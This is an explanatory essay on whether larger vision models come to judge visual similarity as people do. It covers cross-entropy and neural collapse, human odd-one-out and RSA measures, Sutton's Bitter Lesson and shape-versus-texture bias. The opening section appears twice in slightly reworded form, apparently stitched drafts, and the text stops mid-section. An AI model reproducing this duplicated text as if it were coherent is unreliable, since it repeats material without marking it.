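# Does scale make vision models see as people do, or must human judgement be written into the objective?

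## What a classifier is asked to learn, and what counts as human-like

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as dog, wolf or teapot. Almost all classifiers now in use are neural networks, which learn to do this from large collections of labelled photographs. The best-known collection is ImageNet, whose standard version contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

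Someone who can name a dog, a wolf and a teapot in pictures also knows that the dog and the wolf belong together, and uses that knowledge when something unfamiliar turns up. A child who meets a fox for the first time will expect it to behave more like a dog than like a teapot. Psychologists have measured such judgements of likeness for decades, and more recently they and machine learning researchers have begun to compare them with the internal representations of neural networks. They call the agreement they look for representational alignment, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. The word "alignment" is also used for the separate matter of whether an AI system pursues the right goals.

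Researchers disagree about whether a classifier will develop human-like representations once the network and its set of training photographs are large enough, or whether human judgement has to be written into the training. This section starts with what ordinary training rewards, which is narrower than one might expect.

### Objective, representation, scale and prior

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that use adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with random parameters and runs for hundreds of thousands of rounds. In each round, the network processes the next batch of labelled pictures, and a formula turns its answers into one number, the loss, which is high when the answers are bad. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The *objective* is the formula together with the instruction to make the loss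 as small as possible.

Just before giving its answer, a classifier turns the picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand long, called the picture's *representation*. This list is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. The closer two pictures' arrows are, the more alike the pictures are to the network. Closeness is often measured by the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

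*Scale* can mean the number of parameters, the number of training examples or the amount of computation used in training. The three often grow together, but a study that varies only one of them gives little evidence about the other two. A *prior* is anything set before training that favours some generalisations over others. Priors include the network's wiring, the choice of photographs and labels, and any extra term in the objective.

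### Cross-entropy and what it leaves open

The standard objective for classifiers is softmax cross-entropy. Suppose there are $K$ classes. The last step of the network holds one weight vector $\mathbf{w}_j$ and one constant $b_j$ for each class $j$. Given a picture with representation $\mathbf{z}$, the network computes a score for every class, the logit $s_j = \mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j + b_j$, which is large when $\mathbf{z}$ points in the direction of $\mathbf{w}_j$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss for a picture whose correct class is $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of $y$:

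$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log p_y .$$

If the correct class gets probability 0.99, the loss is 0.01. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over all pictures.

The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If a model assigns 0.9 to "dog" for a photograph of a dog, the loss is 0.105, whether the remaining 0.1 goes to "wolf" or to "teapot".

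The labels also underdetermine the representation because different representations can produce exactly the same loss. For example, a representation (3, 1) and a class weight (2, 4) give a logit of 3·2 + 1·4 = 10. If we multiply the first entry of every representation by ten and divide the first entry of every class weight by ten, the pair becomes (30, 1) and (0.2, 4), and the logit is still 10. All the other logits stay the same too, and so do the probabilities and the loss, but the distances and angles between the representations of pictures may change completely. Most training recipes add a small penalty on large parameters. This rules out some of these rescalings, but the penalty, like the loss, doesn't measure how alike two pictures are.

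### Dog, wolf and teapot

Although the objective doesn't specify which classes are alike, it pushes a network to place the wolf away from the dog, as an example with three classes shows.

Suppose each class has a single representation, an arrow of length 1, which also serves as its weight vector. There are no constants, and all logits are multiplied by 5. In the first arrangement, the arrows for dog, wolf and teapot lie 120 degrees apart. In the second, dog and wolf lie 60 degrees apart and teapot lies 150 degrees from each, which is roughly how a person would place them.

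| Arrangement | Loss on dog | Loss on wolf | Loss on teapot | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120° apart | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Dog–wolf 60°, teapot 150° from both | 0.0790 | 0.0790 | 0.0002 | 0.0527 |

In the first arrangement, the correct logit is 5 and the other two are 5 × (−0.5) = −2.5, so each wrong logit is 7.5 lower and the loss is log(1 + 2e<sup>−7.5</sup>) = 0.0011. In the second, the "wolf" logit for a dog picture is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, only 2.5 below the correct one, and the "teapot" logit is −4.33, which is 9.33 below. The loss is log(1 + e<sup>−2.5</sup> + e<sup>−9.33</sup>) = 0.079.

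Both arrangements classify every picture correctly, but the mean loss of the second is almost fifty times that of the first. An algorithm that lowers the loss will therefore push the wolf away from the dog until it is no closer than the teapot. The losses differ so much because of the exponential, which makes the wolf's term rise from 0.0006 to 0.082 when the wolf moves closer, while moving the teapot farther away lowers its term by less than 0.0005.

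Lu and Steinerberger (2020) proved in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss* that the same holds for any number of classes. They took $n$ unit vectors with class weights of fixed length, in a space of at least $n-1$ dimensions, and showed that the loss is lowest when each weight points along its own class's vector and every pair of classes has the cosine $-1/(n-1)$. Their proof relies on the step in the example, that the average of several exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average exponent, so uneven similarities always give a higher loss than even ones. The formula gives an angle of 120 degrees for three classes and 90.06 degrees, almost a right angle, for ImageNet's 1,000. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, and in this optimum a beagle is exactly as far from a basset hound as from a teapot.

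### Neural collapse, and why it stays partial

Lu and Steinerberger treated the representations as free variables, but a real network has to compute them from pixels. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) measured what happens in real networks. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three types on seven image collections, each with the same number of pictures in every class. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training pictures, when the loss was still above zero and could be lowered further. Four changes happened together. The representations of the training pictures in each class moved towards their average. The class averages moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, with cosines approaching $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. The class weights lined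 up with the class averages, and the network came to choose the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues called this process neural collapse and noted that its endpoint contains no tendency to confuse any two classes more than any other two.

They also credited the collapse with better accuracy on new pictures, though their results are more mixed. The typical gain from the extra training was about a third of a percentage point, and on ImageNet accuracy fell in two of the three networks, in one case from 65.0% to 62.4%.

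Ordinary training stops well short of complete collapse, which would leave a classifier with no record of which classes are alike. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the effective rank of the class averages, roughly the number of independent directions over which they spread evenly. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, full collapse would give 99, but a network trained with cross-entropy reached 57.1. In the ten-class CIFAR-10, the figure was 8.6 out of 9, so the shortfall is far larger where there are more classes to separate.

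Their explanation is that a network can lower cross-entropy more easily by making its arrows longer than by moving them apart. In the example, with a multiplier of 20 instead of 5, the arrangement with dog and wolf 60 degrees apart has a mean loss of about 0.00003, far below what the equal arrangement achieved at 5. Equal angles still give a lower loss at the same multiplier, but the difference is now so small that it hardly moves the parameters. The full pattern also requires two conditions that often fail in practice. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), every class must have the same number of examples, and the number of classes must not exceed the number of dimensions in the representation plus one.

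When Koromilas and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing the length of the arrows and changing how the loss contrasts classes with pictures, the networks came within 5% of full collapse on most measures. They also got slightly better at ImageNet (76.7%, up from 75.4%) and clearly better as a starting point for other tasks. So a representation may become more useful by engineers' usual standards while moving towards an arrangement in which no two classes are more alike than any others. This is a reason not to assume that a more human-like representation will also work better.

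Collapse also stays partial because the pictures themselves have structure, and this is the most interesting reason for the present question. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a network using only the merged labels. By the usual measures, the representations collapsed into five clumps. But each clump contained two smaller ones, which corresponded to the original classes and were still there after 1,000 passes through the data. A clustering program given only the representations recovered the ten classes well enough for 93% accuracy on new pictures, about what the same network achieves when trained with all ten labels. The ten-way grouping also appeared early in training, before the five-way grouping that the network was trained to produce.

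Visual similarity between images enters a representation even when the objective doesn't require it, and the objective only partly removes it. This gives some support to the case for scale, but the result is about telling airplanes from dogs, which look nothing alike. A network that separates things that look different may not place wolves near dogs, let alone for the reasons a person would. It is also unsettled how far the collapse extends beyond the training images. Yang and colleagues cite one group that found it only in those images and another that found it in new images and even in new classes.

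### Measuring what people find alike

Testing whether a model's similarities are human-like requires human similarity judgements to compare them with. The direct method is to show people two pictures and ask them to rate the similarity on a numerical scale. However, one person's 5 may be another's 7, and people may not be able to put a number on a similarity they clearly see.

In the arrangement task, a participant drags pictures around a computer screen until the distances between them reflect how similar they are. This is efficient because a single layout of 118 pictures gives distances for all 6,903 pairs. But a screen has only two dimensions, which can't always fit every kind of similarity. A dog may need to be near a wolf because both are canines, and near a slipper because both are found in homes.

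The triplet task uses neither numbers nor layouts. A participant sees three pictures and picks the odd one out, which implies that the other two are closer to each other than either is to the third. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) describes a very large data set of this kind from Martin Hebart and colleagues. The data set uses pictures from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 nameable kinds of object, and holds 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people recruited online. Because 1,854 objects make more than a billion possible triplets, the answers cover little more than a thousandth of them, and the rest have to be estimated with a statistical model of the answers.

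A neural network can take the same test without any further training. One computes the cosine for each of the three pairs, and the picture outside the closest pair is the model's odd one out. Its odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which this matches the human choice. In the example above, the arrangement with the wolf at 60 degrees gives the human answer, the teapot. With all three at 120 degrees there is a three-way tie, and one can only guess. (How actual models do on the test is the subject of a later section.)

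No model can score 100%, because people disagree. Almost everyone would pick the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra. They would disagree more about a knife, a table and a candelabra, because the knife and the table go with dinner but the table and the candelabra are furnishings. Suppose 25 people judge each triplet, 24 of them pick the candelabra in the first, and their answers to the second split 10, 8 and 7. A model does best by giving the most popular answer both times, which matches 34 of the 50 responses. This maximum possible score, 68% in this example, is called the *noise ceiling*.

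Hebart's group estimated the ceiling at 67.22%, give or take about one point, from 1,000 randomly chosen triplets with 25 answers each. Guessing yields 33.3%, so a model that scores 50% has covered about half the distance between guessing and the ceiling. A statistical model that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted directly to the human answers comes close to the ceiling, at about 64%, but it can't replace a vision model because it makes no predictions for images outside the data it was fitted to.

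Ratings and arrangements call for a different comparison, representational similarity analysis, or RSA. The difficulty is that a model has vectors with thousands of entries and a person has none that anybody can read off. RSA gets around this by comparing relations. One writes down the similarity of every pair of pictures according to people, does the same for the model, and correlates the two tables. Four pictures make six pairs, here with invented numbers:

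| Pair | People | Model | Rank, people | Rank, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| teapot–cup | 0.80 | 0.35 | 2 | 4 |
| dog–cup | 0.20 | 0.40 | 3 | 3 |
| dog–teapot | 0.15 | 0.50 | 4 | 2 |
| wolf–cup | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5 | 5 |
| wolf–teapot | 0.05 | 0.10 | 6 | 6 |

The model rates the dog and the teapot as more alike than the teapot and the cup, perhaps because the dog and the teapot were both photographed in a kitchen. Those two pairs swap ranks between the columns, and the other four pairs have the same rank in both. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.77. Because it compares only the order of the pairs, the two columns can use different scales. Here too, disagreement among people limits how well a model can score. If the tables of two groups of people correlated at only 0.8, a model at 0.77 would have almost no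 room to improve.

A correlation of 0.77 doesn't show where the disagreement lies. It could come from one large error, as here, or from many small ones. The method also assumes that agreement about relations is what we want. In a preprint of the survey that supplied the definition of representational alignment, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) trace the idea of comparing two sets of relations to 1970. They note that it leaves open whether two representations capture the same information about the world.

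### Two positions

The best-known case for leaving human knowledge out is *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Looking back over 70 years of research, Sutton argues that general methods that use ever cheaper computation have outperformed, by a wide margin, methods that build in researchers' own understanding. Built-in knowledge helps in the short term, he writes, but the gains later level off and the knowledge even gets in the way, until a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where programs once looked for edges or simple solid shapes and networks with very few built-in assumptions now do much better. He concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". He recommends building in methods for finding structure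 instead, because the structure of the world is too complex to write down by hand.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, argues the opposing view, that a machine needs human-like starting knowledge to generalise as people do. The dog, wolf and teapot illustrate the general argument for this view. Any finite set of examples fits many ways of generalising, and the learner's prior determines which one it adopts. If a network's prior differs from a child's, the two may agree on every picture in the training set and still disagree on the next one. More examples reduce the possible disagreement, but only in the directions in which the examples happen to vary.

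These positions conflict less directly than they seem to. Sutton's evidence is about performance, such as which programs win at chess or recognise more words. He mentions the defeated chess researchers' complaint that people don't play by brute-force search, but he puts it down to disappointment at losing. Someone can accept his whole history and still think that the best-performing network will work very differently from a person. *The Bitter Lesson* implies human-like representations only with an extra premise, for instance that all sufficiently capable models come to represent the world in the same way and that people represent it that way too. Researchers have argued for something close to this, and a separate section covers their argument.

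It is also unclear what should count as building knowledge in. Sutton objects to building in researchers' theories of their own thinking. A million answers to an odd-one-out question are data rather than a theory, and a network can learn from them by the same general method it uses for labels. Labels also contain human knowledge, since somebody decided that beagles and basset hounds should have separate names and that all teapots could share one. Training a model on human similarity judgements may therefore ignore the bitter lesson or follow it. I think it follows the lesson, provided enough judgements can be collected, but Sutton's essay does not settle the question.

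## What a classifier is asked to learn, and what counts as human-like

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label, such as dog, wolf or teapot, from a fixed list. Almost all classifiers now in use are neural networks, which learn to do this from large collections of labelled photographs. The best-known collection is ImageNet, whose standard version has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

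Someone who can name a dog, a wolf and a teapot in a picture also knows that the dog and the wolf belong together, and uses that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things. A child who meets a fox for the first time, for example, will expect it to behave more like a dog than like a teapot. Psychologists have measured such judgements of similarity for decades, and more recently they and machine learning researchers have begun to compare them with the internal representations of neural networks. They call the agreement they look for representational alignment, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. The word "alignment" is also used for the separate matter of whether an AI system pursues the right goals.

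Researchers disagree about whether a classifier will develop human-like representations once it is large enough and has seen enough photographs, or whether somebody has to write human judgement into its training. This section starts with what ordinary training rewards, which is narrower than one might expect.

### Objective, representation, scale and prior

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers called parameters, which are random when training begins. The network processes a batch of labelled pictures, a formula turns its answers into one number, the loss, which is high when the answers are bad, and an algorithm nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats these steps, batch after batch, for many thousands of rounds. The *objective* is the formula together with the instruction to make the loss as small as possible.

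Just before a classifier gives its answer, it turns the picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand, called the picture's *representation*. This list is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The closer together two pictures' arrows are, the more alike the network treats them. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

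*Scale* can mean the number of parameters, the number of training examples or the amount of computation used in training. The three often grow together, but we may learn little about the other two from a study that varies one. A *prior* is anything set before training that favours some generalisations over others. The network's wiring, the choice of photographs, the choice of labels and any extra term in the objective are all priors.

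### Cross-entropy and what it leaves open

The standard objective for classifiers is softmax cross-entropy. Suppose there are $K$ classes. The last step of the network holds one weight vector $\mathbf{w}_j$ and one constant $b_j$ for each class $j$. Given a picture with representation $\mathbf{z}$, the network computes a score for every class, the logit $s_j = \mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j + b_j$, which is large when $\mathbf{z}$ points in the direction of $\mathbf{w}_j$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss for a picture whose correct class is $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of $y$:

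$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log p_y .$$

If the correct class gets probability 0.99, the loss is 0.01. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over all pictures.

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If a model assigns 0.9 to "dog" for a photograph of a dog, the loss is 0.105 whether the remaining 0.1 goes to "wolf" or to "teapot".

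The labels also don't determine the representation, because different representations can give exactly the same loss. A representation (3, 1) and a class weight (2, 4) give a logit of 3·2 + 1·4 = 10. If we multiply the first entry of every representation by ten and divide the first entry of every weight by ten, the pair becomes (30, 1) and (0.2, 4), and the logit is still 10. This rescaling leaves every logit, probability and loss unchanged, but it can greatly change the distances and angles between the representations of different pictures. Most training recipes add a small penalty on large parameters, which rules out some of these rescalings, but the penalty, like the loss, doesn't measure how alike two pictures are.

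### Dog, wolf and teapot

Although the classification objective does not specify which classes are alike, it pushes a network to place the wolf away from the dog. Three classes are enough to show this.

Suppose each class has a single representation, an arrow of length 1, which is also its weight vector. Leave out the constants and multiply all logits by 5. In the first arrangement, the three arrows lie 120 degrees apart. In the second, dog and wolf lie 60 degrees apart and the teapot lies 150 degrees from each of them, which is roughly how a person would draw it.

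| Arrangement | Loss on dog | Loss on wolf | Loss on teapot | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120° apart | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Dog–wolf 60°, teapot 150° from both | 0.0790 | 0.0790 | 0.0002 | 0.0527 |

In the first arrangement, the correct logit is 5 and the other two are 5 × (−0.5) = −2.5. Each wrong logit is therefore 7.5 below the correct one, and the loss is $\log(1 + 2e^{-7.5}) = 0.0011$. In the second, a dog picture gives "wolf" a logit of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is only 2.5 below the correct one, and "teapot" a logit of −4.33, which is 9.33 below. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-2.5} + e^{-9.33}) = 0.079$.

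Both arrangements classify every picture correctly, but the mean loss of the second is almost fifty times that of the first. An algorithm that lowers the loss will therefore push the wolf away from the dog until it is no closer to the dog than the teapot is. Because the loss depends on an exponential, bringing the wolf closer raises its term from 0.0006 to 0.082, while moving the teapot farther away lowers its term by less than 0.0005.

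The same holds for larger numbers of classes, as Lu and Steinerberger (2020) proved in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*. They took $n$ unit vectors with class weights of fixed length, in a space of at least $n-1$ dimensions, and showed that the loss is lowest when each weight points along its own class's vector and the vectors of any two classes have cosine $-1/(n-1)$. Their proof uses the same step as the example. The average of several exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average exponent, so uneven similarities give a higher loss than even ones. The angle between any two classes is 120 degrees for three classes and 90.06 degrees, almost a right angle, for ImageNet's 1,000. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, but at this optimum the beagle class is as far from the basset hound class as from the teapot class.

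### Neural collapse, and why it stays partial

Lu and Steinerberger treated the representations as free variables, but a real network has to compute them from pixels. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three types on seven collections of images, with the same number of pictures in each class. They continued training long after the networks had practically stopped making mistakes on the training pictures, because the loss is still above zero at that point and can be lowered further. Four changes happened together. The representations of the training pictures in each class moved closer to their average. The class averages moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, with the cosines approaching the value in Lu and Steinerberger's theorem. The class weights lined up with the averages.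 The network increasingly chose the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues called this process neural collapse, and noted that at its endpoint there is no tendency to confuse any two classes more than any other two.

They also said the collapse improved accuracy on new pictures, but their results are mixed. The median gain from the extra training was about a third of a percentage point, and on ImageNet two of the three networks got worse, one falling from 65.0% to 62.4%.

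If the collapse were complete, a trained classifier would have no record of which classes are alike, but ordinary training stops well short of that. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the effective rank of the class averages, which is roughly the number of independent directions over which they spread evenly. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, full collapse would give an effective rank of 99, and cross-entropy training reached 57.1. On the ten-class version, CIFAR-10, it reached 8.6 out of 9, so the shortfall was far larger with more classes.

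Their explanation is that a network has an easier way to lower cross-entropy, which is to make its arrows longer without moving them apart. In the dog, wolf and teapot example, raising the multiplier from 5 to 20 gives the arrangement with dog and wolf 60 degrees apart a mean loss of about 0.00003, far below what the equal arrangement achieved at 5. Equal angles still have an advantage at 20, but it is too small to move the parameters much. Two other conditions for the full pattern may also fail. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) states that every class must have the same number of examples, and that there can be at most one more class than the representation has dimensions.

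Koromilas and colleagues then closed the loophole by fixing the length of the arrows and changing how the loss contrasts classes with pictures. They calculate that the networks reached at least 95% of full collapse. The networks also did slightly better on ImageNet (76.7%, up from 75.4%) and became a better starting point for other image tasks. So a representation can become more useful by the standards engineers normally apply while moving towards an arrangement in which no two classes are closer than any other two. We therefore can't assume that a more human-like representation will work better. Pushing networks towards this arrangement doesn't always help, though. A rival method that imposes equal angles in advance did far worse than plain cross-entropy on the same tasks, averaging 54.6% against 67.0%.

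Collapse also stays partial because the pictures themselves have structure, and this reason bears more directly on scale. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a network only on the merged labels. By the usual measures, the representations collapsed into five clumps, but each clump contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes and were still there after 1,000 passes through the data. Clustering the representations, without the original labels, recovered the ten classes well enough for 93% accuracy on new pictures, about what the same network achieves when trained on all ten labels. The ten-way grouping also appeared early in training, before the five-way grouping the network was trained to produce.

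This result is encouraging for those who put their hopes in scale, because representations capture similarity between pictures without being trained to, and the training objective only partly removes it. But the result is about telling airplanes from dogs, which look nothing alike. A network that separates things that look different does not necessarily place wolves near dogs, let alone for the reasons a person would. It is also unsettled how far the collapse extends beyond the training pictures. Yang and colleagues cite one group that found it only in the training pictures and another that found it in new pictures and even in new classes.

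### Measuring what people find alike

Judging whether a model's similarities are human-like requires human similarity judgements for comparison. The direct method is to show people two pictures and ask them to rate the similarity on a numerical scale. However, one person's 5 may be another's 7, and people may not be able to put a number on a similarity they clearly see.

In the arrangement task, a participant drags pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect how similar they seem. This is efficient because a single layout of 118 pictures gives distances for 6,903 pairs. But a screen has only two dimensions, which limits how many kinds of similarity a layout can capture. For example, a dog may need to be near a wolf because they are related animals and near a slipper because both are found in homes.

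In the triplet task, a participant sees three pictures and picks the odd one out, without having to give numbers or layouts. The choice shows that the participant finds the other two more similar to each other than either is to the third. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million such answers from 5,301 online workers, using THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 nameable kinds of object. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) describes this dataset. The 1,854 objects make more than a billion possible triplets, so the answers cover little more than a thousandth of them.

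The same test works on a neural network without further training. The model's odd one out is the picture outside the pair with the highest cosine. Its odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which this picture matches the human choice. In the example above, the arrangement with the wolf at 60 degrees gives the human answer, the teapot. With all three at 120 degrees, the pairs tie and one can only guess.

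No model can score 100%, because people disagree. The candelabra is the obvious odd one out when shown with a cat and a dog, but the choice is less clear when it is shown with a knife and a table, since the knife and table go with dinner while the table and candelabra are furnishings. Suppose 25 people answer each triplet, 24 of them pick the candelabra in the first, and the answers to the second split 10, 8 and 7. A model that gives the most popular answer both times will agree with 34 of the 50 responses, so the highest possible score, called the *noise ceiling*, is 68%.

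Hebart's group collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 randomly chosen triplets and estimated that the best possible score is 67.22%, give or take about one point. Guessing scores 33.3%, so a model that scores 50% is about halfway between guessing and that ceiling. VICE, a statistical model that works directly from the human answers, comes close to the ceiling at about 64%, but unlike a vision model, it can't handle images outside those answers.

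Ratings and arrangements call for a different comparison, representational similarity analysis, or RSA. The difficulty is that a model has vectors with thousands of entries and a person has none that anybody can read off. RSA gets around this by comparing relations. One writes down the similarity of every pair of pictures according to people, does the same for the model, and correlates the two tables. Four pictures make six pairs, here with invented numbers:

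| Pair | People | Model | Rank, people | Rank, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| teapot–cup | 0.80 | 0.35 | 2 | 4 |
| dog–cup | 0.20 | 0.40 | 3 | 3 |
| dog–teapot | 0.15 | 0.50 | 4 | 2 |
| wolf–cup | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5 | 5 |
| wolf–teapot | 0.05 | 0.10 | 6 | 6 |

In this model, the dog is closer to the teapot than the cup is, perhaps because the dog and teapot photographs both show a kitchen floor. Dog–teapot and teapot–cup have therefore traded ranks, while the other four pairs have the same ranks as in the human judgements. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.77. Because it compares only the order of the pairs, the model's similarity scale need not match the human one. Human disagreement limits this measure too. If the tables of two groups of people correlated at only 0.8, a model at 0.77 would have almost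 no room to improve.

A single correlation doesn't show where the disagreement lies. A value of 0.77 could come from one large error, as here, or from many small ones. The method also assumes that agreement about relations is what we want. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the 2025 survey, traces the idea of comparing two sets of relations to work from 1970 and notes that such methods leave open whether two representations capture the same information about the world.

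### Two positions

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, is the best-known case for leaving human knowledge out. Looking back over 70 years of research, Sutton argued that general methods which exploit ever cheaper computation have far outperformed methods into which researchers put their own understanding. In the pattern he describes, researchers build knowledge into their systems, which helps in the short term but later levels off and even gets in the way. A breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, search and learning on a larger scale. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Early vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, while modern networks keep little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter all over the picture, and do much better. Sutton concludes that "building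 in how we think we think does not work in the long run". He argues that people should instead build in methods for finding structure, because the structure of the world is too complex to write down by hand.

The cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman take the opposing view in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), arguing that a machine needs human-like starting knowledge to generalise as people do. The example of the dog, the wolf and the teapot gives one reason to agree. Any finite set of examples is consistent with many ways of generalising, and the learner's prior determines which one it adopts. If a network's prior differs from a child's, the two may agree on every picture in the training set and still disagree on the next one. More examples leave less room for disagreement, but only along the dimensions in which those examples vary.

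These positions conflict less directly than they seem to, because Sutton's evidence is about performance, such as which program wins at chess or which system recognises more words. He mentions that the defeated chess researchers complained that brute search was not how people played, and he calls them bad losers. Someone can accept his whole history and still think that the network that performs best will work differently from people. *The Bitter Lesson* implies human-like representations only with an extra premise, for instance that all sufficiently capable models converge on one representation of the world and that people have it too.

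It is also unclear what should count as building knowledge in. Sutton objects to building in researchers' theories of their own thinking. A million answers to an odd-one-out question are data, not a theory, and a network can learn from them by the same general method it uses for labels. Labels are also human knowledge, since someone decided that beagles and basset hounds should have separate names and that all teapots could share one. So a team that trains a model on human similarity judgements could plausibly claim to be following the bitter lesson, at least if it can collect enough judgements.

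### Accuracy, similarity, generalisation

Whether a model sees as people do can mean at least three things, which the debate often confuses. The first is whether the model is as accurate as people. This is the easiest to test and the least informative here, since both arrangements of dog, wolf and teapot are perfectly accurate. Higher accuracy also need not make a model more human-like in other ways. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues review findings that better object recognition models often agree less with human judgements.

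Human-like can also mean that the model finds the same things alike and makes the same mistakes as people. Two observers who each name 90 of 100 pictures correctly can fail on the same ten or on entirely different ones. Similarities and mistakes are related, but they need separate measurements. When the angle between "dog" and "wolf" is 60 degrees, a dog picture leaves 7.6% of the probability for "wolf" and less than a hundredth of one percent for "teapot". If the picture is blurred and the model gets it wrong, it will probably answer "wolf", as a person would. If "wolf" and "teapot" are at equal angles from "dog", the wrong answer is as likely to be "teapot".

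The hardest question is whether the model generalises as people do. People told that dogs can catch a certain disease will suspect that wolves can too, but not teapots. Suppose a network extends the new fact to whatever has a high cosine with the dog. When the arrows are 120 degrees apart, the wolf and the teapot both score −0.5, so the network treats them alike. In the other arrangement, the wolf scores 0.5 and the teapot −0.87, so the network makes the same inference as a person. This is why researchers interested in generalisation study similarity so closely. Human-like similarity leads to human-like generalisation in this toy example with three arrows, but the same review notes that in real networks, closer agreement with human representations does not always lead to better performance or more human-like behaviour.

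## Shape, texture and shared mistakes: comparing larger models with people

People and image classifiers can be equally accurate at naming pictures while relying on different cues. The best-known difference is that people rely on an object's shape, while the networks of the 2010s seemed to rely on its surface texture. Scale has reduced this difference more than most others, so it is a good first case for the view that human-like vision comes with larger models and more photographs.

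Most of those networks were convolutional, built from many layers of small filters. They did badly on sketches, which show an object's shape without its surface detail, yet they still recognised pictures that kept their texture after their overall layout was destroyed. These findings didn't fit the view, held by many researchers, that such networks combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and then combine the parts into a whole object such as a car.

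### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the two explanations with pictures in which shape and texture point to different answers. They used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the surface of another, to combine photographs of objects with pictures of textures, such as animal skin or many bottles side by side. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, 80 for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, chair and truck. All four networks in the study had named every source picture correctly, so an odd answer to a combined image couldn't be due to a failure to recognise the originals.

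Human participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. The noise limits feedback that the human visual system normally uses and these networks lack. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and they knew there was no right or wrong answer. The networks received the same images, and the experimenters grouped the networks' 1,000 possible labels into the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

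*Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. If a network names the shape in 15 of 100 images, the texture in 45 and something else in 40, its shape bias is 15/60, or 25%. People scored 95.9%. The networks scored between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet), with GoogLeNet at 31.2% and ResNet-50 at 22.1%. ResNet-50, a widely used network with about 25 million parameters, appears in nearly every comparison below. When shown a cat with elephant skin, it gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

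Cross-entropy rewards any cue that leads to the right label, so the training objective doesn't favour shape. Texture is enough to classify much of ImageNet. BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50, classifies images from small patches without using their spatial arrangement. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, it still ranked the correct class in its top five for 70% of ImageNet images.

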